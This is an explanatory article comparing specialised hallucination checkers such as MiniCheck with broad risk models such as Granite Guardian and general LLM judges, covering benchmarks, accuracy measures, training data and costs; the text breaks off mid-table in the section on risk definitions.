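# Specialised checkers and general models for detecting hallucinations: task accuracy against breadth of risk coverage

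## What a hallucination checker decides and how its accuracy is measured

Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they produce statements that have no basis in their source text, even when that text is part of their input. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites a public leaderboard from October 2026 on which the latest models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic had hallucination rates between 6.5 and 19.2 percent when summarising a text. A hallucination checker is a second piece of software, nearly always a language model itself, that compares a statement with its source and decides whether the source supports it.

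Checkers matter most in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a system fetches documents for a user's question and a language model writes an answer from them. Operators can use a small model trained only to compare answers with the retrieved documents, a safety model that also checks for threats, slurs and much else, or a large general model given suitable instructions. Developers publish accuracy figures for all three, but they use different data and measures, so comparing the figures requires first establishing what each one measures.

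### The task

Tang and colleagues (2024), in *MiniCheck*, write the task as a function:

M(D, c) → 1 (supported) or 0 (unsupported)

A checker compares a claim c, usually a single sentence of a model's answer, with a source text D, called the grounding document. The claim counts as supported only if the document supports every fact in it, so a sentence with four facts is unsupported if the document supports only three. Where several documents are available, Tang and colleagues run the check on each and take the highest result, so one supporting document is enough. They assume that no claim needs two documents read together, and that each sentence makes sense without the sentences before it. The second assumption is doubtful for any sentence that opens with a pronoun.

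Hallucination checking grew out of textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one text, if true, makes another true. Entailment datasets usually label the second text as entailed, contradicted or neutral. A checker merges the last two labels into one, unsupported. If a document gives a company's revenue as $5 million, a claim that it was $6 million is unsupported, and so is a claim about the chief executive's age if the document never mentions it.

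Researchers use "groundedness" and "factual consistency" for the same property, which differs from truth. *TRUE* (Honovich et al., 2022) counts only the information in the grounding text, not facts about the real world, partly because people with different knowledge and beliefs disagree about what is true in general. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) applies the same rule, so a correct statement that the document does not entail is unsupported. Under this rule, a claim that repeats a mistake in the document is still grounded.

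A checker therefore cannot establish whether an answer is true if the model gave it from memory, without documents. LLM-AggreFact's benchmark page, *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, leaves this problem, "closed-book" factuality, to a separate line of research. An operator can still use a checker on such an answer by searching for evidence afterwards and checking each sentence against it, but the verdict then depends on the search as well as the checker.

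### A wrong date made of right words

*Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the source document covers Andy Warhol's film *Eat*. According to the document, Jonas Mekas first showed the film on July 16, 1964, at the Washington Square Gallery at 530 West Broadway. A second paragraph includes Mekas's date of birth, December 24, 1922. The claim begins "The film Eat was first shown by Jonas Mekas on December 24, 1922" and ends with the correct gallery and address. Its only error is giving Mekas's date of birth as the date of the screening.

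A very simple checker counts how many of the claim's words appear in the document. All 22 words of this claim do. With the correct date, the count is still 22 out of 22, so this method cannot tell the true version from the false one.

The weakness shows up in a large test by Honovich and colleagues. They evaluated a word-overlap score using AUC (explained below), where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Its AUC averaged 63.8 across nine datasets and was 51.1 on PAWS, a dataset of sentence pairs that share most of their words but often differ in meaning. A large model trained on entailment averaged 81.5 across the same nine datasets and reached 86.4 on PAWS.

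Checking the *Eat* claim requires matching each date to the right event. IBM, which develops Granite Guardian, publishes a later version's output on this case. The model's written reasoning includes the sentence about the screening and the one with Mekas's dates, identifies December 24, 1922 as his birth date, and marks that phrase as the error. Its final output is "yes", which here means that the risk is present and the claim is unsupported. Tang and colleagues use the opposite convention, in which 1 means that the claim is supported.

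### Three kinds of detector

A specialised checker is a model trained only to judge factual consistency. One example is the best model in the MiniCheck paper, which has 770 million parameters. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size.

Granite Guardian is a broad risk model whose first release covered ten risks, including groundedness, violence, profanity, social bias and jailbreaking (attempts to manipulate a model past its safeguards). The operator gives the model the text and the definition of one risk, and the model returns yes or no for that risk.

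The third option is to use a general model as a judge. A large language model such as GPT-4, with no training for the task, receives only a written instruction to compare the claim with the document. The newer "decision models", which several companies released in 2026, also let the user supply the question, but they return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing prose. The same model can also route customer requests or classify intentions. According to Hobbs and Hinson, decision models held the top five places on the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard in mid-November 2026.

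A model can be called general because it covers many risks, like Granite Guardian, or because it can do many tasks, like GPT-4, which is also very large. A model that covers more risks is not necessarily larger. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a specialised checker from the company Bespoke Labs, is listed at 8 billion parameters in lytang's *MiniCheck & LLM-AggreFact*, a collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The larger Granite Guardian also has 8 billion, so the two differ in breadth but hardly in size. Padhi and colleagues also compare their models with an 11-billion-parameter model that only does entailment, while their own smaller model, with 2 billion parameters, covers all ten risks. But when a 770-million-parameter checker loses to a 27-billion-parameter decision model, we cannot tell from the result alone whether size or training made the difference.

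### Balanced accuracy

The share of verdicts that are correct is a poor measure when one class dominates. In one widely used test set, only about 10 percent of the claims are unsupported, so a program that always returned "supported" would be right about 90 percent of the time without detecting a single unsupported claim.

Balanced accuracy repairs this by scoring each class separately and averaging:

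balanced accuracy = ½ × [ TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP) ]

TP is the number of supported claims that the checker passes and FN the number it wrongly rejects. TN is the number of unsupported claims it catches and FP the number it lets through. Suppose a checker produces these results on 100 claims:

| | Verdict: supported | Verdict: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| 90 supported claims | 72 | 18 |
| 10 unsupported claims | 3 | 7 |

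A checker that passes 72 of 90 supported claims (80 percent) and catches 7 of 10 unsupported ones (70 percent) has a balanced accuracy of 75 percent, the average of the two rates. Its raw accuracy is 79 percent, lower than the 90 percent scored by a program that always returns "supported", but that program's balanced accuracy is only 50 percent.

A stricter checker that passed 63 of the 90 and caught 8 of the 10 would also score 75. Two checkers with the same score can therefore make different mistakes, and Do Rosario and Atef found a real example with nearly equal scores. On 495 claims, the decision model Jev scored 73.27 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 73.83, a difference well within the noise. Yet Jev let through 23.2 percent of the unsupported claims, compared with 14.1 percent for Astra. That difference matters to an operator whose main fear is a hallucination reaching a customer. Balanced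 accuracy gives both kinds of error equal weight, but few operators would consider them equally serious.

A checker's score also depends on how results are averaged across datasets. The LLM-AggreFact convention is to take the plain mean of the balanced accuracies on each dataset. When Do Rosario and Atef also pooled all the claims into one table, Jev's score rose from 73.3 to 79.3, although its verdicts were the same.

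### Scores, thresholds and AUC

Most trained checkers produce a score, then compare it with a threshold to reach a verdict. Granite Guardian, for instance, adds up the probabilities of the "yes" variants among the 20 most likely first words of its output, does the same for "no", and takes the share of "yes" as the probability of risk. The checker flags a claim if the score is above the threshold, which is usually 0.5. Lowering the threshold catches more unsupported claims but also flags more supported ones.

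AUC measures the scores without any threshold. It is the probability that a random unsupported claim has a higher alarm score than a random supported one, with ties counting half:

AUC = P(s_unsupported > s_supported) + ½ × P(s_unsupported = s_supported)

The name stands for "area under the curve". The curve plots the share of unsupported claims caught against the false alarm rate, the share of acceptable claims flagged, as the threshold moves from one end of the scale to the other. Take six claims in order of alarm score:

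| Alarm score | Human label |
|---|---|
| 0.45 | unsupported |
| 0.40 | unsupported |
| 0.30 | supported |
| 0.20 | unsupported |
| 0.10 | supported |
| 0.05 | supported |

Pairing each of the three unsupported claims with each of the three supported claims gives nine pairs. The unsupported claim scores higher in eight of them, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. In the ninth, the unsupported claim scores 0.20 and the supported claim 0.30. Despite the high AUC, the detector flags no claims at the customary threshold of 0.5, so its balanced accuracy is 50 percent. At a threshold of 0.35, it flags two of the three unsupported claims and no supported ones, which raises its balanced accuracy to 83 percent. The AUC is the same at both thresholds because it depends only on the order of the scores.

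A detector's measured performance can depend heavily on its threshold. SummaC-CV, a specialised checker from 2022, had an average balanced accuracy of 62.1 when Tang and colleagues fixed the threshold at the midpoint of its range, and 71.3 when they tuned it separately for each dataset. The same tuning raised the score of their own 770-million-parameter model by only 0.4 points. In Padhi and colleagues' tests on harmful content, ShieldGemma-27B and the 2-billion-parameter Granite Guardian had similar AUCs (0.772 and 0.782), but at their default settings ShieldGemma caught 29.5 percent of the harmful items and Granite Guardian caught 74.7 percent.

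Tuning solves this problem, but it requires labelled examples from the application, which a team launching something new often doesn't have. Tang and colleagues therefore treat the untuned score as the main one, which seems right for anyone buying a checker off the shelf.

AUC has a different problem with prompted judges. Do Rosario and Atef found that OpenAI's interface for GPT-6 Astra rejects requests for probabilities, so the judge gives only a label. AUC can still be computed from labels of 0 and 1, but because so many scores are tied, the result is exactly the balanced accuracy. Comparing it with the AUC of a checker that gives graded scores would usually favour the checker unfairly.

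### What the two benchmarks contain

TRUE, the 2022 benchmark of Honovich and colleagues, joins 11 existing datasets from four tasks, with 105,121 examples in all.

| Task | Datasets and number of examples | Share supported | Origin of the claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | FRANK 671; SummEval 1,600; MNBM 2,500; QAGS-CNN/DM 235; QAGS-XSum 239 | 10–82% | Mostly summarisation systems of the time |
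| Dialogue | BEGIN 836; Q² 1,088; DialFact 8,689 | 34–58% | Dialogue models in BEGIN and Q²; conversational claims with Wikipedia evidence in DialFact |
| Fact verification | FEVER 18,209; VitaminC 63,054 | 35–50% | Mostly human annotators working from Wikipedia |
| Paraphrasing | PAWS 8,000 | 44% | Automatic word swaps and back-translation |

People labelled the examples, under rules that varied by dataset. In FRANK, MNBM and QAGS, three annotators judged each item and the majority judgement became the label. In SummEval, a summary counts as consistent only if all three experts gave it full marks. In Q², three of the paper's authors labelled the responses, with one person labelling each. Padhi and colleagues use nine of the datasets, omitting FEVER and VitaminC, which together contain more than three quarters of the examples.

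The MiniCheck paper introduced LLM-AggreFact, which originally had ten datasets. Nearly all the claims in them come from recent generative models. Tang and colleagues excluded datasets with deliberately planted errors because they thought such errors look unnatural. The figures below are for the original test sets.

| Dataset | Claims | Number | Unsupported | Mean document length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
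| AggreFact-CNN | News summaries | 558 | 10% | 563 words |
| AggreFact-XSum | News summaries, in a different style | 558 | 49% | 370 words |
| TofuEval-MediaSum | Summaries of interviews | 726 | 24% | 922 words |
| TofuEval-MeetingBank | Summaries of city council meetings | 772 | 19% | 915 words |
| WiCE | Wikipedia sentences by human writers | 358 | 69% | 1,683 words |
| REVEAL | Steps in models' reasoning | 1,710 | 77% | 103 words |
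| ClaimVerify | Sentences from generative search engines | 1,088 | 27% | 1,841 words |
| FactCheck-GPT | Single facts taken from models' answers | 1,566 | 76% | 100 words |
| ExpertQA | Answers to questions from experts in 32 fields | 3,702 | 20% | 506 words |
| LFQA | Long answers to everyday questions | 1,911 | 41% | 380 words |

The maintainers later added RAGTruth, which *HalluGuard* (2025) describes as annotated model outputs grounded in retrieved passages. RAGTruth has 16,371 test claims, more than the other ten datasets combined, and brings the total to 29,320. It still counts for one eleventh of the leaderboard average, the same as WiCE, which has 358 claims.

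According to the benchmark's page, expert annotators assigned all the labels; for TofuEval, the annotators were linguists. Where the original labels included partial support, Tang and colleagues relabelled it as unsupported. Both benchmarks contain some wrong labels.

TRUE and LLM-AggreFact use different metrics because they compare different kinds of checker. Honovich and colleagues tested 12 scoring methods on TRUE, from word overlap to entailment probabilities. The scores had no common cut-off, so they used AUC, which ranks methods without needing one. *WeCheck* (2022), a specialised checker tested on TRUE, reports AUC for the same reason. LLM-AggreFact compares trained checkers with prompted models that return only a label, so it uses balanced accuracy, which works for both. Granite Guardian's AUC of 0.854 on the TRUE datasets and the top balanced accuracy of 79.5 on LLM-AggreFact are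 therefore on different scales, and no formula converts one into the other.

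## The case for a small checker trained only on factual consistency

The first argument for small checkers is that systems have to run them often. Tang and colleagues observe that summarisation, retrieval-augmented answering and later checks of an answer written from memory all require comparing a statement with a document. This task is narrow, but a single answer can require many comparisons. In an earlier test, model-written biographies of 110 to 150 words contained 26 to 41 separate facts each, so comparing every fact with five documents took 130 to 205 checks per biography.

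An operator who uses GPT-4 as a checker pays at every check for a large model with abilities the task doesn't need, such as writing code and translating Hungarian. The maintainers of LLM-AggreFact warn that verifying a response with GPT-4 can easily cost more than ten times as much as producing it. They would rather use a small model that only checks factual consistency, with training data that concentrates on the hard cases. Such a model would be cheaper, but it is contested whether the right data would also make it about as accurate as GPT-4.

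### From entailment models to AlignScore

Early checkers were simply entailment models. ANLI-T5-11B, the large entailment model tested on TRUE, started as T5, a general text model with 11 billion parameters. According to the appendix of *TRUE*, it was then trained on ANLI for 25,000 steps of 32 examples each. ANLI is an entailment dataset with about 163,000 training examples, so the training went through them about five times. People wrote the examples to fool existing models, and none of them was a language model's hallucination.

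Later developers used smaller models and training data closer to the task. *WeCheck*, with 0.4 billion parameters, was trained with weak supervision, meaning that its labels came from imperfect automatic sources instead of human annotators. (A later section compares its TRUE scores with Granite Guardian's.) Others used synthetic data. According to *A synthetic data approach for domain generalization of NLI models* (2024), training on TrueTeacher, a synthetic dataset for factual consistency, gave better results than training on ANLI. This is unsurprising, since TrueTeacher has only the two labels a checker needs.

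AlignScore, the strongest specialised checker before MiniCheck, has 355 million parameters and was trained on 4.7 million examples. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024) describes its training and scoring. AlignScore's developers converted datasets from seven language tasks, including question answering, paraphrase and information retrieval, into source-claim pairs labelled by how well the two agree. To score an answer, AlignScore splits the source into chunks of about 350 tokens (words or parts of words) and the answer into sentences. It scores every sentence against every chunk, keeps each sentence's highest score, and averages those scores.

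This method works on text of any length, but it has two drawbacks. A sentence that draws on two distant chunks is never checked against all its evidence at once. And in a ten-sentence answer, one invented sentence lowers the average score by at most a tenth.

### How MiniCheck makes its training data

Tang and colleagues thought that existing checkers failed on claims with several facts, and on facts whose evidence lies in more than one sentence. In their example, a summary of a broadcast interview says that some airlines consider weather and labour problems beyond their control, "but experts disagree". In the interview, the expert blames the airlines for labour problems but accepts weather as an excuse. One of the four facts in the summary sentence is therefore unsupported, and a checker can find it only by reading several remarks together.

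Training data of this kind hardly existed. Entailment datasets did not contain such cases, and researchers needed the few collections of real model errors for testing. So Tang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to build examples in two ways.

The first, claim-to-document generation, starts from a claim that a person wrote. An invented example is "Ines Moreau designed the Alder Street library, which opened in 1962."

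1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into atomic facts, each with a single piece of information. Here there are two: Moreau designed the library, and the library opened in 1962.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination. For the designer, these could be "The architect of the town hall also designed the Alder Street library" and "Ines Moreau was the architect of the town hall". For the date, they could be "The library opened in the same year as the swimming baths" and "The swimming baths opened in 1962".
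3. GPT-4 writes a passage that conveys all four sentences in its own words, under instructions not to state the conclusions. The passage supports the claim without ever saying directly who designed the library or when it opened.
4. GPT-4 writes another passage with one of the four sentences missing. Tang and colleagues keep it only if GPT-4 confirms that the other half of the pair, together with the claim's remaining facts, does not imply the fact in question.
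5. The facts are then recombined into every possible smaller claim, and each of these inherits a label from the facts it contains.

Suppose step 4 drops the sentence saying that the library and the baths opened in the same year. The passage still mentions the library, Ines Moreau and 1962, but it now gives that date only for the baths. This is the same kind of error as the wrong date in the *Eat* example, and counting shared words doesn't help detect it.

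The labels for the invented claim look like this:

| Passage | Moreau designed the library | The library opened in 1962 | Both facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | supported | supported | supported |
| One designer sentence missing | unsupported | supported | unsupported |
| One date sentence missing | supported | unsupported | unsupported |

Removing one half of a pair at a time gives four incomplete passages, in addition to the complete one. With three claims for each passage, a single sentence yields 15 training examples, 7 supported and 8 unsupported. Every claim appears with both labels, so the model has to use the passage and can't rely on whether a claim sounds false.

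The labels also come largely from how the examples are constructed. GPT-4 judges only in step 4, on a few short sentences, where it is more accurate than on a whole document. This matters because a small model that merely copied GPT-4's verdicts would also copy its mistakes.

The weakness of this method is that GPT-4 wrote all the documents, so the second method, document-to-claim generation, uses human-written ones. It divides a document into three chunks, and GPT-4 summarises each in a sentence. Tang and colleagues assume that these summaries are correct, because language models rarely make mistakes on such short passages. The method then splits each summary into facts, deletes sentences from the chunk one at a time, and checks each fact against the remaining text. The summary keeps the label "supported" only if the remaining text still supports all its facts. The method also pairs each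 summary with the other two chunks of the same document, which make difficult cases because they are on the same subject and may repeat some of the information. In this second method, a language model's verdict does determine the labels, which was later criticised.

The two methods produced only about 14,000 examples. For the best version, MiniCheck-FT5, Tang and colleagues added 21,000 examples from ANLI, choosing ones that earlier entailment models had got wrong. They then trained Flan-T5-Large, a general text model, on all 35,000. Adding more ANLI examples did not help.

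### Scores and costs in 2024

These were the results on the ten original datasets of LLM-AggreFact, with the threshold fixed in advance:

| Model | Parameters | Training examples for the task | Balanced accuracy | Cost of the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | undisclosed | none | 75.3 | $107 |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 770 million | 35,000 | 74.7 | $0.24 |
| Claude 3 Opus | undisclosed | none | 74.1 | $165 |
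| AlignScore with MiniCheck's data | 355 million | 14,000 more | 72.7 | $0.20 |
| AlignScore | 355 million | 4.7 million | 70.4 | $0.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | undisclosed | none | 69.6 | $4.75 |
| Flan-T5-Large with ANLI only | 770 million | 163,000 | 61.4 | $0.24 |
| T5-NLI-Mixed | 11 billion | 1.7 million | 61.0 | $7.39 |

The most informative comparison is between the two versions of Flan-T5-Large, which have the same size, architecture and running cost. The one trained on MiniCheck's data scored 13.3 points higher, with about a fifth as many examples. AlignScore had already been trained on 4.7 million examples, and training it on 14,000 new ones still raised its score by 2.3 points.

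T5-NLI-Mixed, an entailment model distinct from ANLI-T5-11B, is 14 times the size of MiniCheck-FT5 but scored 13.7 points lower. So neither size nor narrow training is enough without suitable data. Part of T5-NLI-Mixed's deficit may come from the fixed threshold, which lowered SummaC-CV's score by nine points on the same benchmark, but the threshold seems unlikely to explain all of it. Size still helped, as Tang and colleagues attribute MiniCheck-FT5's two-point lead over their two smaller versions to its larger model.

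Independent evidence supports the importance of data, most strongly for small models. *A synthetic data approach for domain generalization of NLI models* tested GNLI, a synthetic entailment dataset, on the TRUE benchmark. GNLI improved the average result over the best alternative dataset by 6.85 percent for the smallest T5, 3.26 percent for T5-Large and 2.03 percent for the 11-billion-parameter version.

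GPT-4 cost about 450 times as much as MiniCheck-FT5 for nearly the same accuracy. At the average price per claim, the 130 to 205 checks for one short biography would have cost between $1.07 and $1.69 with GPT-4 and less than half a cent with MiniCheck-FT5. These prices are not directly comparable, because Tang and colleagues paid OpenAI's charges for GPT-4 but priced their own hardware at $0.80 an hour. The $0.24 for MiniCheck-FT5 therefore covers 18 minutes of a fully occupied processor, whereas an operator with a few hundred claims a day would also pay for a lot of idle time.

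Frontier models have not become cheaper for checking claims. GPT-6 Astra cost $8.93 per thousand claims in October 2026, according to Do Rosario and Atef, compared with about $8.26 for GPT-4 in the 2024 test. But the decision model Jev cost $0.048, and its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from Astra's. MiniCheck-FT5 costs about $0.019, though that figure is based on different claims and excludes a vendor's margin. A small checker is still hundreds of times cheaper than a frontier model, but an operator no longer needs a model trained only on factual consistency to get a low price.

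### Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B and FactCG

Bespoke Labs applied the same idea to a larger model later in 2024. Its Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B was trained on synthetic examples generated by Llama-3.1-405B, a general model from Meta with 405 billion parameters. On the enlarged benchmark of 11 datasets, it scored 77.4, and *HalluGuard* lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 77.2, GPT-4o at 75.9 and Llama-3.1-405B at 74.4. The checker beat Llama by three points at about a fiftieth of its size. LLM-AggreFact's maintainers credit Bespoke Labs' selection of the data. That is plausible, but outsiders cannot test it because the selection process is proprietary.

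The score was still close to the best in November 2026. In Hobbs and Hinson's copy of the leaderboard from that month, the highest published average was 79.45, for nimble-v4-max, a decision model with 27 billion parameters. A smaller version with 9 billion scored 77.8. Both also come from Bespoke Labs. The company's newer general product of similar size is only 0.4 points ahead of its old specialised one, and Hobbs and Hinson caution that a gap of a point or less may mean nothing.

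MiniCheck was trained on claims that were too easy to verify. *FactCG* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) counted how many connected facts a checker has to follow to verify a claim. In MiniCheck's document-to-claim data, 71 percent of the claims needed only one. In real model outputs from RAGTruth, the share was between 43 and 51 percent, depending on the task, and some claims needed four or more.

Lei and colleagues made harder examples by having GPT-4o turn a document into a graph, with people and things as points and the relations between them as links. They selected chains of three or four links and prompted the model to write a claim covering the whole chain. For the unsupported version, the model removed one relation from the document. The deletion determines the label, so no model has to judge whether the claim is supported. They took further examples from two existing sets of multi-step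 reasoning questions.

Lei and colleagues added these examples to MiniCheck's training data and kept its base models, so the comparison is nearly controlled. The best version, built on DeBERTa-v3-Large (435 million parameters), scored 77.2, against 74.1 for the same base model trained on MiniCheck's data alone. The other two base models gained 1.0 and 1.2 points. GPT-4o scored 75.9 in the same table. All these scores use a threshold tuned for each dataset, so the 77.2 is not directly comparable with Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B's 77.4. Lei and colleagues also ran each experiment only once.

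They also tested whether these checkers combine evidence, as MiniCheck's data was meant to teach. They took supported claims from WiCE that need at least two sentences of evidence, then deleted one of the necessary sentences. A checker that combined the evidence would accept the claim before the deletion and reject it afterwards. Of the claims it accepted at first, AlignScore rejected only 18 percent after the deletion, while MiniCheck-FT5 rejected 37 percent and the FactCG version of the same model rejected 46 percent. The synthetic data clearly changed the models' behaviour in the intended direction. However, MiniCheck-FT5 and the FactCG version still accepted more than half of these claims after the deletion, which is a serious weakness that a good benchmark average can hide.

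### Training small models to reason

The checkers described so far give a verdict directly. Since 2025, several developers have built checkers from small general models that write out their reasoning first.

HalluGuard is one of these, with 4 billion parameters. In *HalluGuard*, Bergeron and colleagues, who built it, describe starting with 250,000 English web documents and keeping 86,024 after filtering. Llama-3.3-70B rewrote each document in one of 18 styles and produced a claim about it. Half the claims follow from the document, a quarter contradict it and a quarter add something not in it. A large model (Qwen3-32B) and a tiny one (Qwen3-0.6B) then each wrote reasoning, a verdict and a justification, giving a pair of responses for each claim. Bergeron and colleagues dropped any pair in which the large model missed the intended label, or in which two further models did not both prefer its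 response, leaving 75,360 pairs. They trained HalluGuard to prefer the large model's response in each pair.

HalluGuard scored 75.7 on LLM-AggreFact, compared with 73.8 for Qwen3-4B, the model it started from, and 77.6 for Qwen3-32B. It beat Qwen3-4B by 11.2 points on WiCE and 8.8 on ClaimVerify, but scored lower than Qwen3-4B on five of the 11 datasets.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Diagnosis*, started from the same Qwen3-4B and used reinforcement learning. They took 4,500 Wikipedia articles and had language models write tasks and answers for them. Then they damaged some of the answers, for example by changing a red rose to a pink one or breaking one step in a calculation. In other cases they removed the relevant facts from the source. Several models, including Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, checked the labels of the resulting 18,453 examples. During training, the model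 writes a group of responses to each example, and the algorithm reinforces the ones that earn more than the others in the group. The reward is

R = R_structure + ½ R_accuracy + ½ R_location

The first term rewards a complete report in the required format, the second rewards a correct verdict, and the third rewards finding the sentences that contain the error.

The resulting checker, HDM-4B-RL, averaged a macro F1 of 79.65 across the six test sets in the HaluBench collection and a seventh, SummEval. F1 combines the share of flagged items that are errors with the share of errors that are flagged, and macro F1 averages the F1 scores of the two classes.

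| Model | Parameters | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | undisclosed | 82.62 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 81.70 |
| HDM-4B-RL | 4 billion | 79.65 |
| Lynx-8B, a specialised checker | 8 billion | 77.25 |
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 4 billion | 76.74 |
| GPT-4.1 | undisclosed | 75.37 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 7 billion | 68.48 |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 783 million | 62.30 |

HDM-4B-RL beat GPT-4.1, but so did Qwen3-4B before any special training. Unlike GPT-4.1, the Qwen models and o4-mini in this table reason before they answer. The two larger reasoning models stayed ahead of HDM-4B-RL. The section on how well checkers handle unfamiliar tasks discusses the older checkers' low scores on these tests, which include financial calculations.

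The size of the gains matters more to the overall case than the ranking. Specialised training added 1.9 points to Qwen3-4B in HalluGuard and 2.9 in HDM-4B-RL. In 2024, better data had added 13 points to Flan-T5-Large. The benchmarks and methods differ, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they fit the pattern in the GNLI results, where special data adds less when the starting model is better. Small general models are now good enough at checking that a developer has to work fairly hard to gain two or three points.

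### How much the size of the reader matters

Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026), in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, tested size more directly. In their system, a small open model processes the source and the answer, and the system records the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes. These show, for instance, how strongly the model attends to the source as it processes each word of the answer. A separate classifier, rather than the model itself, then uses 18 kinds of signal to estimate whether the answer contains a hallucination.

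Singh and colleagues trained one classifier on labelled examples from five datasets and another on RAGTruth alone. They repeated the experiment with seven reader models of between 0.5 and 9 billion parameters. On RAGTruth, the best AUC for each reader was between 0.814 and 0.837, even though the largest was eighteen times the size of the smallest. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters did slightly better than one with 8 billion. All seven beat ReDeEP, an earlier method with an AUC of 0.733 that needs access to the internals of the model that wrote the answer.

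This supports the view that a checker does not need a large model, with some reservations. All seven systems share one of the 18 signals, the score of a separate trained checker called HHEM. That could make the systems look more alike than their readers are, although the attention signals carried most of the weight in one of the component classifiers. The systems' scores were also modest, though close together. On LLM-AggreFact, which was not used in training, their balanced accuracies were 5.1 to 7.9 points below that of MiniCheck-FT5. Singh and colleagues attribute this gap to their decision to cut training documents to 1,200 characters, when the benchmark's documents average about 3,000.

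Narrow training helped on the dataset used for training. The classifier trained only on RAGTruth had a higher AUC on that dataset than the general classifier in 35 of 36 comparisons and tied in the other.

### A verdict without reasons

A common objection to small checkers is that they return a number without an explanation. An editor told that a 30-word sentence is unsupported still has to find out which part is wrong. Tang and colleagues accept this as a limitation of MiniCheck and suggest splitting each claim into atomic facts and checking them separately, so that the editor can see which fact failed.

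Splitting a claim into separate facts makes the verdict easier to interpret, but not reliably more accurate. In one set of tests, it raised GPT-4's score by 0.3 points and AlignScore's by 1.1, but lowered MiniCheck-FT5's by 1.4. It also multiplies the number of checks by two to four. One likely reason for MiniCheck-FT5's lower score is that false alarms accumulate. If a checker correctly passes 95 percent of supported facts, and its errors are independent, it will pass only 81 percent of supported claims that contain four facts.

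Hobbs and Hinson's system, GauntletScore, shows both effects. It breaks claims into parts and checks them with several models. On AggreFact-CNN, where each claim is a several-sentence summary, it caught 33 of the 57 unsupported claims, compared with 21 for one of its component models alone. On WiCE it passed only 71 percent of the supported claims, while the same model alone passed 88 percent. The system also combines the models' answers by its own rules, so splitting claims explains only part of these results.

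The other remedy is a checker that writes out its reasoning, and the reported gains in accuracy are large. With reasoning turned off, *HalluGuard*'s score fell from 75.7 to 67.6, and HDM-4B-RL's from 79.65 to 70.13. In *ThinknCheck*, Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026) report an even larger difference for a 1-billion-parameter model. They had GPT-4o-mini write reasoning for examples from LLM-AggreFact's development set and kept the 24,100 in which its verdict matched the human label. The model trained on verdicts with reasoning scored 78.1 on the test set, while one trained on the verdicts alone scored 57.5.

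The 78.1 can't be compared fairly with Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B's 77.4, because Rao and colleagues trained on examples from the same datasets as the test. The 57.5 also seems too low to represent small checkers without reasoning, since MiniCheck-FT5, which is smaller and gives its verdict directly, scored 74.7 without training on the benchmark. On a second test, of scientific claims, the version without reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 21.7, far below the 50 expected from guessing, which suggests faulty output or training more than poor judgement. Reasoning probably helps small general models, but by less than 20 points.

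The quality of the explanations is harder to establish. Bergeron and colleagues had GPT-4o grade HalluGuard's justifications on RAGTruth, and they scored about the same as Qwen3-32B's for relevance (4.36 against 4.41 out of 5) and consistency (4.51 against 4.47). These grades measure how well a justification reads and fits the source, which is useful to an editor, but not whether the stated reason produced the verdict.

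Liu and colleagues tested whether their model, HDM-4B-RL, could locate errors in 285 summaries that each contained at least one. It recognised 92 percent of the summaries as faulty but scored only 59 out of 100 for locating the faulty sentences, and about half the passages it quoted as errors did not match the summary's wording exactly. With the same single prompt, Qwen3-32B scored 65 for location and GPT-4.1 scored 59.

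A checker can also name the type of error. *InFi-Check* (2026) trained two general models, each with 8 billion parameters, to do this using the same data. Across six test sets, the version based on Qwen3 averaged 83.7, AlignScore averaged 80.5, and the version based on Llama 3.1 averaged 77.5. The choice of starting model therefore made a difference of about six points between checkers of the same size and training data.

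Explanations also reduce the price advantage of small checkers. HDM-4B-RL takes about 1.8 times as long with reasoning as without it. Qwen3-32B, which is more accurate and needs no special training, takes about 2.2 times as long as HDM-4B-RL. An operator who needs reasons with every verdict therefore saves a little over half the running time by using HDM-4B-RL, a much smaller saving than the 450-fold difference in cost between MiniCheck-FT5 and GPT-4.

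## The case for one model that detects many risks

A groundedness checker covers only one of the ways a deployed system can fail. A support assistant that retrieves documents and operates other software, for example, may receive harmful requests or attempts to bypass its safeguards. It may also retrieve irrelevant documents or call a tool with the wrong arguments. Even a grounded answer can fail to address the question. In an example from Padhi and colleagues, a user asks in what month the AFL season originally began, and the model answers that it now begins in February. If a retrieved document gives February as the current start, a groundedness checker should pass this answer.

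The argument for a single broad model is that it is easier to run, test and extend than a set of separate detectors, one for each failure. An operator hosts one set of weights, learns one prompt format, and covers a new risk by writing a new definition instead of adding a new model. IBM has taken this idea furthest. In IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*, IBM Fellow Kush Varshney says no other single guard model is as comprehensive as IBM's.

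Easy extension to new risks matters most to teams with little data. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends that developers use a model that works from a written policy if they lack the samples to train a good classifier for each risk. Training MiniCheck took 14,000 constructed examples for a single risk, and a team with ten risks would have to build a similar dataset for each.

### A risk definition in the prompt

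Granite Guardian is a general language model that IBM trained further to give yes-or-no verdicts on one risk at a time. The operator's software puts the text and the risk definition into a template. In version 3.0, the filled template for the *Eat* claim looks like this, in paraphrase:

| Part of the prompt | Content |
|---|---|
| Task | Act as a safety agent and decide whether the assistant's message is harmful under the definition below |
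| Context message | The text about *Eat* and Jonas Mekas |
| Assistant message | The claim that Mekas first showed the film on December 24, 1922 |
| Risk definition | The answer makes claims that the context contradicts or does not support |
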